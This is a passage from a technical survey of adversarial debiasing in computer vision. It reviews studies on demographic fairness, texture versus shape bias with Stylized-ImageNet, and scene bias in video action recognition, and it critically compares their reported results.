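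Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, reported worse results. In two tasks on CelebA and two on UTKFace, another face dataset, the adversary lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points. The gap between groups narrowed in three of the four tests, but accuracy fell in all four, even for the group the network served worst. Their own method trains the features to reveal the group, the opposite of what a DANN does, and trains a separate classifier for each group. It keeps a group's classifier only if that classifier does at least as well as the ordinary network on held-out data. This method raised accuracy in all four tests, but it requires knowing each new person's group.

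Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, also keep group information in the features to deal with biased annotations. In one of their tests, the outlines that serve as training labels are too small in many photographs of women. An adversary could hide gender from the features without correcting these outlines. Their network instead learns a separate adjustment of its features for each gender, then applies the men's adjustment to everyone. It doesn't need gender labels for new images, but someone has to decide which group has the better annotations.

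The most careful comparison is by Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They tuned every method, including ordinary training, separately on each dataset and averaged five runs. The adversarial method they tested is the one by Madras and colleagues. The gap is the difference in accuracy between groups.

| Collection: task, attribute | Accuracy, ordinary → adversary (%) | Gap, ordinary → adversary (points) |
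|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair, gender | 86.57 → 86.55 | 6.76 → 6.93 |
| UTKFace: gender, race | 92.75 → 93.17 | 2.26 → 2.61 |
| FairFace: ethnicity, gender | 66.76 → 66.44 | 0.87 → 1.76 |
| Facet: visible face, gender | 67.55 → 70.74 | 4.31 → 2.82 |
| Waterbirds: species, background | 85.63 → 85.72 | 2.87 → 3.56 |

With this much tuning, the adversary no longer lowered accuracy much, but it narrowed the gap between groups only on Facet. The selection rule favoured versions that were at least as good as ordinary training for both groups, so it may often have picked a weak adversary that changed little. Randomly distorting the training images, which has nothing to do with gender, raised accuracy for the worse-served group on all five collections, but it too narrowed the gap only on Facet. Large pre-trained models that answer questions about images still had gaps between groups, and larger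 versions did not consistently have smaller gaps.

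## Texture in object recognition

An adversary can also target a cue unrelated to people, such as texture. Wrinkled skin is good evidence that an animal is an elephant, but a classifier that depends on it may fail on a drawing of one. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reported that standard image networks rely on textures far more than people do. This finding gave other researchers a reason to remove texture from the features. The paper also provided a way to alter textures, which let researchers make a second domain from any collection of photographs.

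### A cat with elephant skin

The paper is about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50, which detect the same small patterns at every position in an image and combine them layer by layer. Many researchers assumed that the early layers detect edges and the later ones assemble them into parts and whole shapes. The BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that processes an image only in small patches, gave one reason to doubt this. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of a cat, its top five predictions include the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

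To find out which cue matters more, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another. In their best-known example, a cat has the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. It gave the altered image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and the next most probable classes were indri (a lemur) and black swan.

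The full *cue-conflict test* has 1,280 such images, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures in 16 categories. All four networks in the study classified every one of the source images correctly. Ten people also took the test. They saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called *shape bias*, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

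If a network labels 20 of these images "cat", 60 "elephant" and 20 something else, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. The score ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

### Stylized-ImageNet

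If textures are enough to classify ImageNet photographs, a network trained on them may learn little about shapes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of one of 79,434 paintings, chosen at random. The painting is unrelated to the photograph's label, so its textures don't help predict the label.

The repainting works on the features of a network. Each feature has a value at every position in the image, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ over those positions. The method replaces the photograph's mean and standard deviation with those of the painting:

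new value = σ_painting · (value − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting

Suppose a feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in the photograph, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in the painting. A position with the value 6 is one standard deviation above the photograph's mean, so its new value is 11, one standard deviation above the painting's mean. The feature remains strong in the same places, which roughly preserves the layout of the scene. A decoder then turns the new features back into an image.

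A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs included the right label in its top five guesses for 16.4% of the stylized images. One trained on stylized images reached 79.0%, and its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the model trained on photographs. The BagNet with 9 × 9 patches reached only 10.0% even after training on stylized images, so small patches were no longer enough to identify the object.

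The effect on ordinary photographs depended on how the team combined the two collections. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's top prediction was correct, and the mean average precision of an object detector built on the network.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Object detection (mAP, %) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 |
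| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Joint training lowered accuracy on photographs by 1.5 points. A further round of training on ImageNet then raised it to 0.6 points above the original level, though the longer training may explain some of that gain. The network started from the weights of an ordinary ImageNet network, then made 45 passes over the joint data and 60 more over ImageNet. Joint training did make the network more robust. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, fog and blur, none of which it had been trained on, its error score fell from 76.7 to 69.3.

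### Manufacturing a domain

Photographs and their stylized copies can serve as the two domains of a DANN. The adversary then has to tell photographs from repainted copies. (MNIST-M, the set of digits blended into colour photographs, was an earlier manufactured domain.)

An invented example shows how this discourages the use of texture. Half the photographs show elephants and half show cats. One feature detects wrinkled grey skin, so it is active for 50% of the photographs. Few paintings contain anything similar, so it is active for only 5% of the copies. An adversary that predicts "photograph" when the feature is active and "copy" otherwise is right for 50% of the photographs and 95% of the copies, or 72.5% overall. A second feature detects the outline of a trunk and is active for half the images in each domain, so it gives the adversary no information and the network can keep it.

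A manufactured domain avoids the main difficulty with gender because every photograph has a stylized copy with the same label. All classes are therefore equally common in both domains, and the base-rate bound is zero. The adversary also cannot use the class to guess the domain, whereas it could on CIFAR-10S. The copies have labels, unlike the target domain in Ganin and colleagues' experiments, so confusing stylized cats with photographed elephants would increase the network's label loss.

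The labels on the copies can also discourage a feature that the adversary misses. Suppose the paintings contained so much grey, wrinkled paint that the skin feature was active for half the copies, regardless of the animal. The feature would then be equally common in both domains, so an adversary given only that feature could not distinguish them. Colour escaped detection in the same way on Colored MNIST. The label loss would still discourage the skin feature, because the feature would identify elephants among the copies no better than chance.

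Invariance can still reduce accuracy, because texture often helps identify the class. If the features of each class had the same distribution in both domains, the label predictor would be right equally often on photographs and on copies. Its accuracy on photographs could therefore be no higher than the best accuracy possible on the copies, which lack much of the useful texture. The loss of accuracy would be small for telling a cat from an elephant but could be large for telling one soup from another.

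Besides changing texture, style transfer alters colours, blurs some contours and leaves traces of its own. An adversary may identify the copies by those traces, in which case the feature extractor can defeat it by ignoring them while relying just as much on fur or skin. Even if the extractor does learn to rely less on texture, features that are the same for photographs and paintings might still differ for sketches. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the methods it tested fail on Colored MNIST because they achieve invariance only on the training domains.

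### Dice, pets and food

The most detailed test of this idea is by Brochu (2019), in *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*. It uses four collections of images, in roughly increasing order of difficulty:

- 16,000 images of dice with 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 20 faces, filmed on a table against six backgrounds
- 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs
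- 10,223 photographs of 120 breeds of dog, some of them nearly identical, such as miniature and standard schnauzers
- 101,000 photographs of 101 kinds of food, including five soups

Brochu stylized all four datasets with Geirhos and colleagues' code and set aside 20% of each for testing. The network was ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and given a new final layer for each task. Brochu trained one version on the original images, one on the stylized images, one on a mixture of the two, and a fourth on the mixture with an adversary and a gradient reversal layer. In the fourth version, both the label predictor and the adversary trained on all the images.

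Each cell below gives the percent accuracy on original test images, followed by the percent accuracy on stylized ones. For breeds and food, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's top five predictions.

| Training | Dice | Cats and dogs | Breeds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.94 / 50.65 | 99.15 / 87.42 | 94.58 / 34.52 | 92.90 / 18.16 |
| Stylized | 99.76 / 99.49 | 97.77 / 96.00 | 85.54 / 74.36 | 77.00 / 71.10 |
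| Mixed | 99.97 / 99.76 | 99.07 / 96.44 | 92.63 / 75.70 | 89.73 / 73.31 |
| Mixed, with adversary | 99.97 / 99.70 | 98.95 / 96.10 | 93.85 / 77.62 | 90.36 / 73.87 |

Mixed training accounts for nearly all of the improvement on stylized images. For breeds, it raised accuracy by 41.2 points over training on original images, and the adversary added another 1.92. For food, mixed training added 55.2 points and the adversary another 0.56. The adversary also raised accuracy on original images by 1.22 points for breeds and 0.63 for food. It made practically no difference for dice, and it slightly lowered accuracy on both kinds of image for cats and dogs.

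For breeds and food, the network trained only on originals remained the best at classifying originals. Mixed training lowered accuracy by 1.95 points on breeds and 3.17 on food, and the adversary recovered part of each loss. Brochu accepts that texture or colour may be the best evidence for some tasks. Geirhos and colleagues did report a gain on ImageNet, but only after a final round of training on photographs, which Brochu's networks did not have. This is a more likely reason for the difference than Brochu's suggestion that it might be because Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. According to their appendix, they too started from networks trained on ImageNet.

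The adversary changed accuracy only slightly. The breed test set has about 2,045 images in each version, so the gains amount to roughly 25 more original images and 39 more stylized images classified correctly. The loss on stylized dice is about two images out of 3,200. Brochu gives no margin of error or results from repeated runs, so some or all of these differences may be due to chance.

There is also little sign that the features became more invariant. If they had, accuracy on original and stylized images should have moved closer together. The gap shrank slightly for breeds, from 16.9 points to 16.2, but grew from 16.4 to 16.5 for food and from 2.6 to 2.9 for cats and dogs. Even a crude probe could get some information about the domain from the breed network's guesses. Given the true breed, it could answer "original" whenever that breed was among the network's top five guesses and "stylized"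 otherwise, and it would be right 58% of the time. Brochu did not train a probe for the domain or report the adversary's accuracy.

The adversary may have been too weak to do more. Brochu searched for λ between 0.001 and 0.00001, widening the range if the best value lay at either end, whereas λ rises almost to 1 in Ganin and Lempitsky's schedule. (The paper prints Brochu's limits as 1⁻³ and 1⁻⁵, which both equal 1, presumably in error for 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵.) A search that selects for accuracy will tend to favour a weak adversary whenever a strong one lowers accuracy. Brochu also mentions that the second task may act as regularisation, keeping the network from fitting its training images too closely. That would explain why accuracy on original photographs rose, which would be unexpected if training had only removed texture information that helps to distinguish breeds.

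Brochu concludes that the networks rely more on shape, but did not give them the cue-conflict test. The evidence is their accuracy on stylized images, which also depends on how similar those images are to the networks' training images. For example, the dice classes differ in the number of faces, yet the network trained on originals got only half of the stylized dice right. It may have relied on texture or colour, or it may have recognised shapes in photographs but not in images with brush strokes.

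Kashyap, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Domain Adversarial Methods to Mitigate Texture Bias*, combined stylized images with *edge maps*, which are line drawings computed from the photographs. An edge map removes colour and nearly all texture, and it contains no brush strokes for the adversary to detect. The team treated the photographs as the source domain and the altered versions as the target. They reported higher accuracy than ordinary training (ERM) on three subsets of ImageNet (ImageNet-20, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-9). They also reported high accuracy on ImageNet-R, which consists of artworks and other depictions of ImageNet objects, and on NICO, a collection that also differs from the training data. An advantage over ordinary training does not show that the adversary was responsible, since the altered images produced almost the whole gain without one in Brochu's experiments.

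### Ten runs of each method

Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, examined how far results of this kind can be trusted. They trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each of eight methods, seven of which were meant to reduce texture bias or improve robustness. The DANN was not among them, but a method called SagNet also uses an adversary, in its case to make the features less dependent on style. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, with the standard deviation over the ten runs:

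| Method | ImageNet | Edge maps | Sketches | Cue conflict (shape) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.8 ± 0.2 | 22.6 ± 3.3 | 56.0 ± 1.0 | 22.2 ± 0.9 |
| SagNet | 74.2 ± 0.5 | 25.3 ± 2.0 | 59.2 ± 1.1 | 20.0 ± 0.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 55.9 ± 0.5 | 58.4 ± 3.1 | 70.2 ± 1.4 | 53.7 ± 1.4 |
| Images with conflicting cues, labelled with both classes | 74.4 ± 0.1 | 30.8 ± 5.1 | 60.5 ± 1.2 | 28.9 ± 1.1 |

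Accuracy on unfamiliar images varied considerably between runs and from one pass over the training data to the next. When Kalischek and colleagues chose the pass after which each ordinary network did best on the edge maps, accuracy on those maps averaged 32.6%. When they chose the pass by accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs, the edge-map average was 22.6%. A paper that used the first rule without disclosing it could therefore report a ten-point gain without changing the method.

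They then ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. On the datasets unlike any method's training images, no method was significantly better than ordinary training. They warn that this does not prove the methods are equally good, since more data might reveal a difference.

The test is also rather insensitive to large effects on particular kinds of image. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised accuracy on edge maps from 22.6% to 58.4%, a gain many times the variation between runs, but the ranking shows only that it came first. It also came first on sketches and cue conflicts but last on ImageNet, so its average rank was unremarkable. These tests therefore do not refute the claim that training on altered images helps on drawings. Smaller gains are harder to defend. SagNet's 2.7-point gain on edge maps is about the size of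 the variation between runs, and its accuracy on cue conflicts was lower than with ordinary training.

Brochu's gains are even smaller, but his test images came from the same domains as his training images, and runs vary much less in such cases. Networks trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet varied by only 0.2 points. Runs on the breed collection may vary more, because it is far smaller than ImageNet.

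### Texture, or small pieces of shape?

All these methods assume that the networks depend too much on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test does not show this. The borrowed textures also carry colours and bits of shape, and they cover the background as well as the object. Because a CNN adds up evidence from the whole image, this gives it more evidence for the texture's class. The people taking the test chose between icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

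A more basic objection is that the test measures which cue prevails when shape and texture conflict, which they rarely do in real photographs. Burgert and colleagues instead remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. To remove texture, they use a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To remove shape, they cut the image into squares and shuffle them. A 3 × 3 grid destroys the overall shape but leaves large parts intact, and a 6 × 6 grid breaks up the parts too. The table gives the accuracy on altered images as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals, for 800 photographs in 16 categories.

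| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

On this evidence, the basic ResNet-50 relies mostly on *local shape*, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. Smoothing the texture reduced its accuracy by about a fifth, while breaking up the parts reduced it by almost three quarters. A modern training procedure more than halved people's advantage over the model on the 6 × 6 images without changing its architecture. CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, came closest to people throughout.

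Comparing the columns is only fair if the alterations are equally severe, and the paper's measurements suggest they are not. On a scale where the original image scores 1, smoothing left a texture score of 0.52, but shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left a shape score of 0.18. A network that used both cues equally might therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce each cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the squares.

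Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each image by a fixed set of measurements that doesn't depend on the networks under test, and calculate how well these separate the 16 categories. Let J be the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories. The damage done by an alteration is

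damage = 1 − J after the alteration / J before

If J falls from 2 to 1.2, for example, the damage is 0.4. They blurred images to remove texture and bent them to remove shape, each by varying amounts, then compared the two at equal damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, which restores the conclusion that texture matters more than shape.

This reply also has weaknesses. Blurring removes shape as well as texture. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it left a shape score of 0.66, compared with 0.80 for the filter they preferred. The damage score also depends on the quality of the measurements behind it. Jiang and colleagues reduced these to as many as 512 numbers per image, then looked for the directions that best separate the categories, using the same 800 images on which they calculated J. With so many numbers and so few images, some of the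 separation may be accidental, and a harmless alteration could then register as damage. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the alterations, networks, images and measurements they chose.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape bias score for ignoring how often a network identifies either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. When the CNNs they tested could choose among all their usual labels, the networks identified the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in only 21%. People often disagreed about which texture an image contained.

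Their own test presents each cue in a purer form, using categories that are easy to recognise by shape, such as clocks, or by texture, such as strawberries. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images, although the test depends heavily on the choice of categories. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those that used both cues better tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

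Other evidence comes from unaltered photographs. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, found that accuracy on a class differed by up to 66% between photographs with the class's usual texture and photographs with another. They also found a texture unusual for the true class in over 90% of the photographs that networks misclassified with high confidence. But they identified textures from the network's output, by comparing its response to the photograph with its responses to pure textures. If a network mistakes a snake for a honeycomb, this method will tend to find a honeycomb texture whether or not the photograph contains one. When people chose the best match from four textures, they agreed with the method 61% of the time.

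Whether a network should ignore texture also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections of aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture substantially lowered accuracy on all five, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, which style transfer also changes. An adversary trained on stylized copies of such images would push the network to ignore some of the most useful information for classifying them.

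## Scene background in action recognition

A network that recognises human actions in videos can use the setting as a cue, since most videos of skiing show snow and most videos of basketball show a court. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, trained an adversary to remove information about the scene from such a network's features. Their videos had no scene labels, so they used another network to generate labels for the adversary. They did not test the method on familiar actions in unfamiliar places. Other researchers later did, and disagree about how well it works.

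### How much the scene gives away

UCF-101 is a standard collection of 13,320 short videos showing 101 actions. To find out how much its scenes reveal, Choi and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places, froze it, and trained a linear classifier to predict the action from its features. This classifier was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for guessing. The *scene representation bias*, a measure from earlier work, is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

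B = log(accuracy from scene features / accuracy of guessing) = log(59.7 / 1.0) = 4.09

A score of 0 means that the scene features are no more accurate than guessing. Diving48, which contains 48 kinds of dive filmed in similar surroundings, scores only 1.26, meaning the features are about 3.5 times as accurate as guessing.

The score measures more than the background, because the place network receives the whole frame, including people and their equipment. It also depends on the number of actions, so scores are only roughly comparable between collections with different numbers of actions. In a collection of 51 equally common actions, even perfect accuracy would give a score of only log 51, or 3.93, which is lower than the score for UCF-101.

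### A scene adversary with borrowed labels

Choi and colleagues trained on Mini-Kinetics-200, about 76,000 YouTube clips of 200 actions. Their feature extractor was a CNN that processes 16 frames together, so it can respond to movement as well as appearance. The adversary, a four-layer network, predicted the scene from the features through a gradient reversal layer with λ = 0.5.

The scene labels came from a network trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The network's most probable scene could serve as a *hard label* for each video, but Choi and colleagues got better results from *soft labels*, which keep all the probabilities. The adversary's loss is the sum of −p log q over all the kinds of scene, where p is the probability the scene network gives to each kind and q is the probability the adversary gives to it.

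Many of the 365 categories are nearly the same, which may explain why soft labels work better. Suppose the place network gives "baseball field" a probability of 0.6 and "baseball stadium" 0.4, while the adversary gives them 0.01 and 0.98. With a hard label of "baseball field", the adversary's loss is 4.6, so the feature extractor gets a large reward even though the features still reveal that the scene is related to baseball. With the soft label, the loss is only 2.8. An adversary that gave all 365 scenes equal probability would have a loss of 5.9 in both cases, so the feature extractor gains more by hiding both scenes when the labels are soft.

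A second loss penalises the network for confidently predicting an action when the people in the video are hidden. A person detector finds the people in each video, and the training program fills the boxes around them with the average colour of the frame. The feature extractor and the action classifier are then trained to maximise the entropy of their prediction for this altered video. If only a swimming pool is visible, for example, the network should not predict with confidence whether the hidden person is swimming. Training alternates between this loss and the adversarial objective.

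The masks may also allow a shortcut, in which the network learns to recognise the plain rectangles and gives an uncertain answer whenever they appear, but still relies on the pool in ordinary videos. Choi and colleagues did not test for this.

### Results after fine-tuning

After ordinary training, a scene classifier gave the borrowed label for 29.7% of the held-out videos. After debiasing, the figure was 2.9%, still almost ten times the 0.3% expected from random guessing among 365 scenes, though Choi and colleagues don't report the accuracy of always naming the most common scene. They also don't describe training a new probe on the finished features. In Elazar and Goldberg's work on tweets, such probes found information that the adversary had missed.

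The main test was whether the debiased features worked better on other datasets. Choi and colleagues removed the adversary, gave the network a new action classifier, and trained the whole network further on each dataset. The first two rows give accuracy in percent, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | HMDB-51 | UCF-101 | Diving48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | 53.6 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
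| Debiased pre-training | 56.7 | 84.5 | 20.5 |
| Gain in points | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Gain relative to the original accuracy | 5.8% | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| Share of errors removed | 6.7% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

Debiasing also helped models find when an action starts and ends (mean average precision rose from 36.7% to 38.2%) and locate the person performing it (from 32.5% to 34.5%).

Choi and colleagues argue that the gains were larger where the scene bias was smaller. Across seven train-and-test splits, they found a correlation of −0.896 between the bias score and the relative gain (p = 0.006). This evidence is weaker than it appears because the seven splits come from only three collections, and splits of the same collection are not independent. The result also depends on dividing each gain by the original accuracy, which is very low for Diving48. Diving48 benefited least when gains are measured by the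 share of errors removed.

On HMDB-51, the scene adversary alone raised accuracy from 53.6% to 56.2%, masking alone raised it to 55.1%, and the two together raised it to 56.7%. With hard scene labels, the adversary reached only 54.5% and lowered accuracy on one of the three splits.

None of these experiments tested whether the network could recognise dancing in a shopping mall. The new datasets have their own typical scenes, and fine-tuning could teach the network to rely on scenes again. Better accuracy after fine-tuning shows that the features are a better starting point, but the network may still depend on the scene.

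### Familiar actions in rare places

In *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested action recognition in unfamiliar scenes. They searched YouTube for actions in places where they seldom occur, such as eating watermelon on a farm, and collected about ten clips for each of 104 actions in a dataset called ARAS ("action with rare scenes"). They also split the videos of 200 actions from Kinetics, the larger collection from which Mini-Kinetics was drawn, so that no scene in an action's test videos appeared in its training videos.

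An ordinary network trained on this division was right on 75.1% of normal test videos but only 51.9% of those with new scenes and 51.0% of the ARAS clips. (Videos of rare combinations may also be harder for other reasons.) The table compares several remedies, with accuracy in percent:

| Method | New scenes | ARAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| DANN, with training and test videos as the domains | 52.4 | 53.3 |
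| Choi and colleagues' method | 54.0 | 55.3 |
| SMAD | 55.0 | 58.4 |
| Ordinary training with added web data | 60.7 | 69.2 |

Choi and colleagues' method improved accuracy on ARAS by 4.3 points. Repeated runs with another network suggest that differences above 0.8 points on this test are unlikely to be due to chance. The method also did better than the DANN, even though the DANN had access to unlabelled test videos. A scene adversary has a more specific task than the DANN's adversary, since training and test videos can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the scene.

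Duan and colleagues' method, SMAD, uses several adversaries. One predicts the scene and another the objects, using labels from networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and others can predict events, attributes and context. SMAD also has a small module that learns which parts of the frame to emphasise. On ARAS, the adversaries alone reached 55.8%, the module alone 51.6%, and the two together 58.4%. Duan and colleagues describe adversarial training as fragile because it has trouble converging when the adversarial weights are large. They suspect this happens when the network pools features evenly over the frame and can't give more weight to the person.

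In a test where both scenes and objects were new, a scene adversary raised accuracy from 51.7% to 53.2%. Extra adversaries contributed little more, with accuracy reaching 53.5% when an object adversary was added and 53.8% with all five.

SMAD lowered accuracy on normal videos by only half a point. It also reduced bias amplification. Duan and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information, a score that is 0 when two labels are unrelated. The score for action and scene was 0.487 with the true action labels, 0.498 with an ordinary network's predictions and 0.490 with SMAD's.

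However, their stated aim was close to equalised odds, which requires predictions to be unrelated to the scene among videos *of the same action*. SMAD barely changed that measure (0.376 before and 0.373 after). One might expect this from Reimers and colleagues' argument, since the adversaries also penalise what a correct action label reveals about the scene.

More varied data helped much more than any adversary. Duan and colleagues collected images and videos from the web, sorted those for each action by how common their scenes were, and added the third with the rarest scenes to the training data. This raised accuracy by 18.2 points on ARAS, compared with 7.4 for SMAD, and by 3.6 points on normal videos. Adding SMAD brought ARAS accuracy to 71.6%. Some of the benefit comes from having more data, but choosing rare scenes also helped. In a comparison using only web videos, the third with the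 rarest scenes gave 64.7% on ARAS and a random third gave 62.3%.

### Unknown actions in familiar scenes

Relying on the scene causes different errors when a system must also detect actions absent from its training data. It may mistake an unknown action for a known one because it takes place on a familiar basketball court, or reject basketball as unknown because the game is on a beach. *SOAR* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses both errors with two adversaries.

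The first is a decoder trained to reconstruct the background from the features, while a reversed gradient trains the feature extractor to prevent this. The decoder's target is only the background, because using the whole video would also remove information about the person from the features. The median value of each pixel over several frames provides an estimate of the background. If a pixel shows grass in seven frames and a player's shirt in two, the median is grass. This estimate fails for people who hardly move, so the loss also gives less weight to the regions that the network identifies as most informative about the action.

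The second adversary predicts the scene, as in Choi and colleagues' method, but an additional loss trains it to focus on the person. Zhai and colleagues reason that a scene classifier tends to focus on the background, which can leave scene information in the features for the part of the frame that shows the person.

The network was trained on UCF-101 and tested on whether it was less certain about videos of unknown actions than about videos of known ones. The AUROC was 91.7% without adversaries, 94.1% with the decoder, 93.6% with the scene adversary and 94.6% with both. A scene adversary without the additional loss reached only 92.3%. Performance also depended less on the scene. As the scenes of known actions became less like those in the training data, the AUROC fell about a third more slowly with the adversaries than without them.

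Zhai and colleagues also tested the features on Mimetics, a collection of mimed actions. A mime can pretend to bowl without a ball or a bowling alley, so the network has to recognise the movement. For networks trained on ten actions from Kinetics, the method raised accuracy from 25.3% to 37.2% on mimed versions and from 91.1% to 92.4% on normal videos. The remaining 55-point gap between the two probably also reflects missing objects, which a scene adversary is not designed to address.

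### Swapped backgrounds and frozen frames

Videos of actions against unusual backgrounds are hard to find, and they differ from ordinary videos in other ways too. In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) therefore made test videos by cutting out the people and placing them on photographs of places, computer-generated pictures or wavy stripes. For 86% of the altered HMDB-51 videos, most viewers said that the moving parts showed the named action. Confirming a named action is easier than choosing among 51, but the result shows that the movement usually remained recognisable.

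A network that passes this test may still rely on a person's appearance. It could predict swimming from a swimsuit, or guitar playing from a guitar that nobody is playing. Li and colleagues call this *foreground static bias*. To measure it, they took one frame from each altered video and repeated it to make a video without motion. Neither the background nor movement can reveal the action in these videos, so correct answers must come from the appearance of the person and any objects left in the frame. *Contrasted accuracy* is the share of videos for which a network recognises the action in the moving version but not in the frozen one.

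These are the results on HMDB-51 for a small video transformer pre-trained on Kinetics, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Original videos | New background | New background, frozen | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.9 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 27.8 |
| Choi and colleagues' method | 74.7 | 40.0 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| FAME | 73.8 | 51.4 | 26.9 | 29.7 |
| StillMix | 74.8 | 51.8 | 13.4 | 40.3 |

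FAME pastes the moving parts of training videos onto other backgrounds. It made the network less dependent on the background but more accurate on frozen clips, which suggests that the network relied more on appearance instead. StillMix, Li and colleagues' own method, reduced both kinds of reliance without an adversary. It trains a separate network to predict actions from single frames, then takes frames that this network classifies confidently and blends them into other training videos without changing those videos' labels. A still image of a golf course thus appears faintly in videos of many other actions and becomes less useful as a sign of golf.

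Li and colleagues tested Choi and colleagues' method with two networks on altered versions of three collections, and it lowered accuracy on new backgrounds in five of the six cases. Li and colleagues' results on ARAS also differ from Duan and colleagues'. With the method, one network's accuracy fell from 57.9% to 55.1%, and the other's barely changed.

Differences in training data may explain part of this disagreement. Duan and colleagues trained a network from random weights on videos selected to have common scenes, so the scene was an unusually strong shortcut. Li and colleagues used the full Kinetics collection for their ARAS test and started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They also adapted Choi and colleagues' method from pre-training to direct training on each collection. The method's benefit evidently depends on the training conditions.

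Pre-training alone made a large difference. For one network without any debiasing, pre-training on Kinetics instead of ImageNet raised average accuracy on HMDB-51 videos with new backgrounds from 15.0% to 38.0%. StillMix reached 37.0% with ImageNet pre-training. Li and colleagues suggest that Kinetics is large enough to contain a reasonable balance of backgrounds and other static cues.

### One network, moving and frozen clips

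Most of the adversaries described so far need labels for the bias they should remove. *ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) avoids the need for these labels by repeating one frame to fill a whole clip, which keeps the people, objects and background but removes the motion. The network can then learn to recognise the action in the moving clip and fail on the frozen one.

ALBAR has no separate adversary. The same feature extractor and action classifier process both clips, and the training loss is

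L = L_moving − L_frozen − 4·H_frozen + 10·G_frozen

L_moving and L_frozen are the ordinary losses for predicting the action. The minus sign in front of L_frozen reverses its gradient for both the classifier and the features, whereas a DANN reverses the gradient only for the features. H_frozen is the entropy of the prediction for the frozen clip. G_frozen measures how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in the frozen clip's pixels. The weights 4 and 10 gave the best results in the team's tests.

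The entropy term is necessary for much the same reason as the confusion loss. With only the reversed loss, the network can continue to recognise the action in the frozen clip and confidently give a wrong answer. Fioresi and colleagues observed this in their experiments on HMDB-51:

| Terms for the frozen clip | Original videos | New background | New background, frozen | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
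| None | 73.9 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 27.8 |
| Reversed loss | 72.6 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
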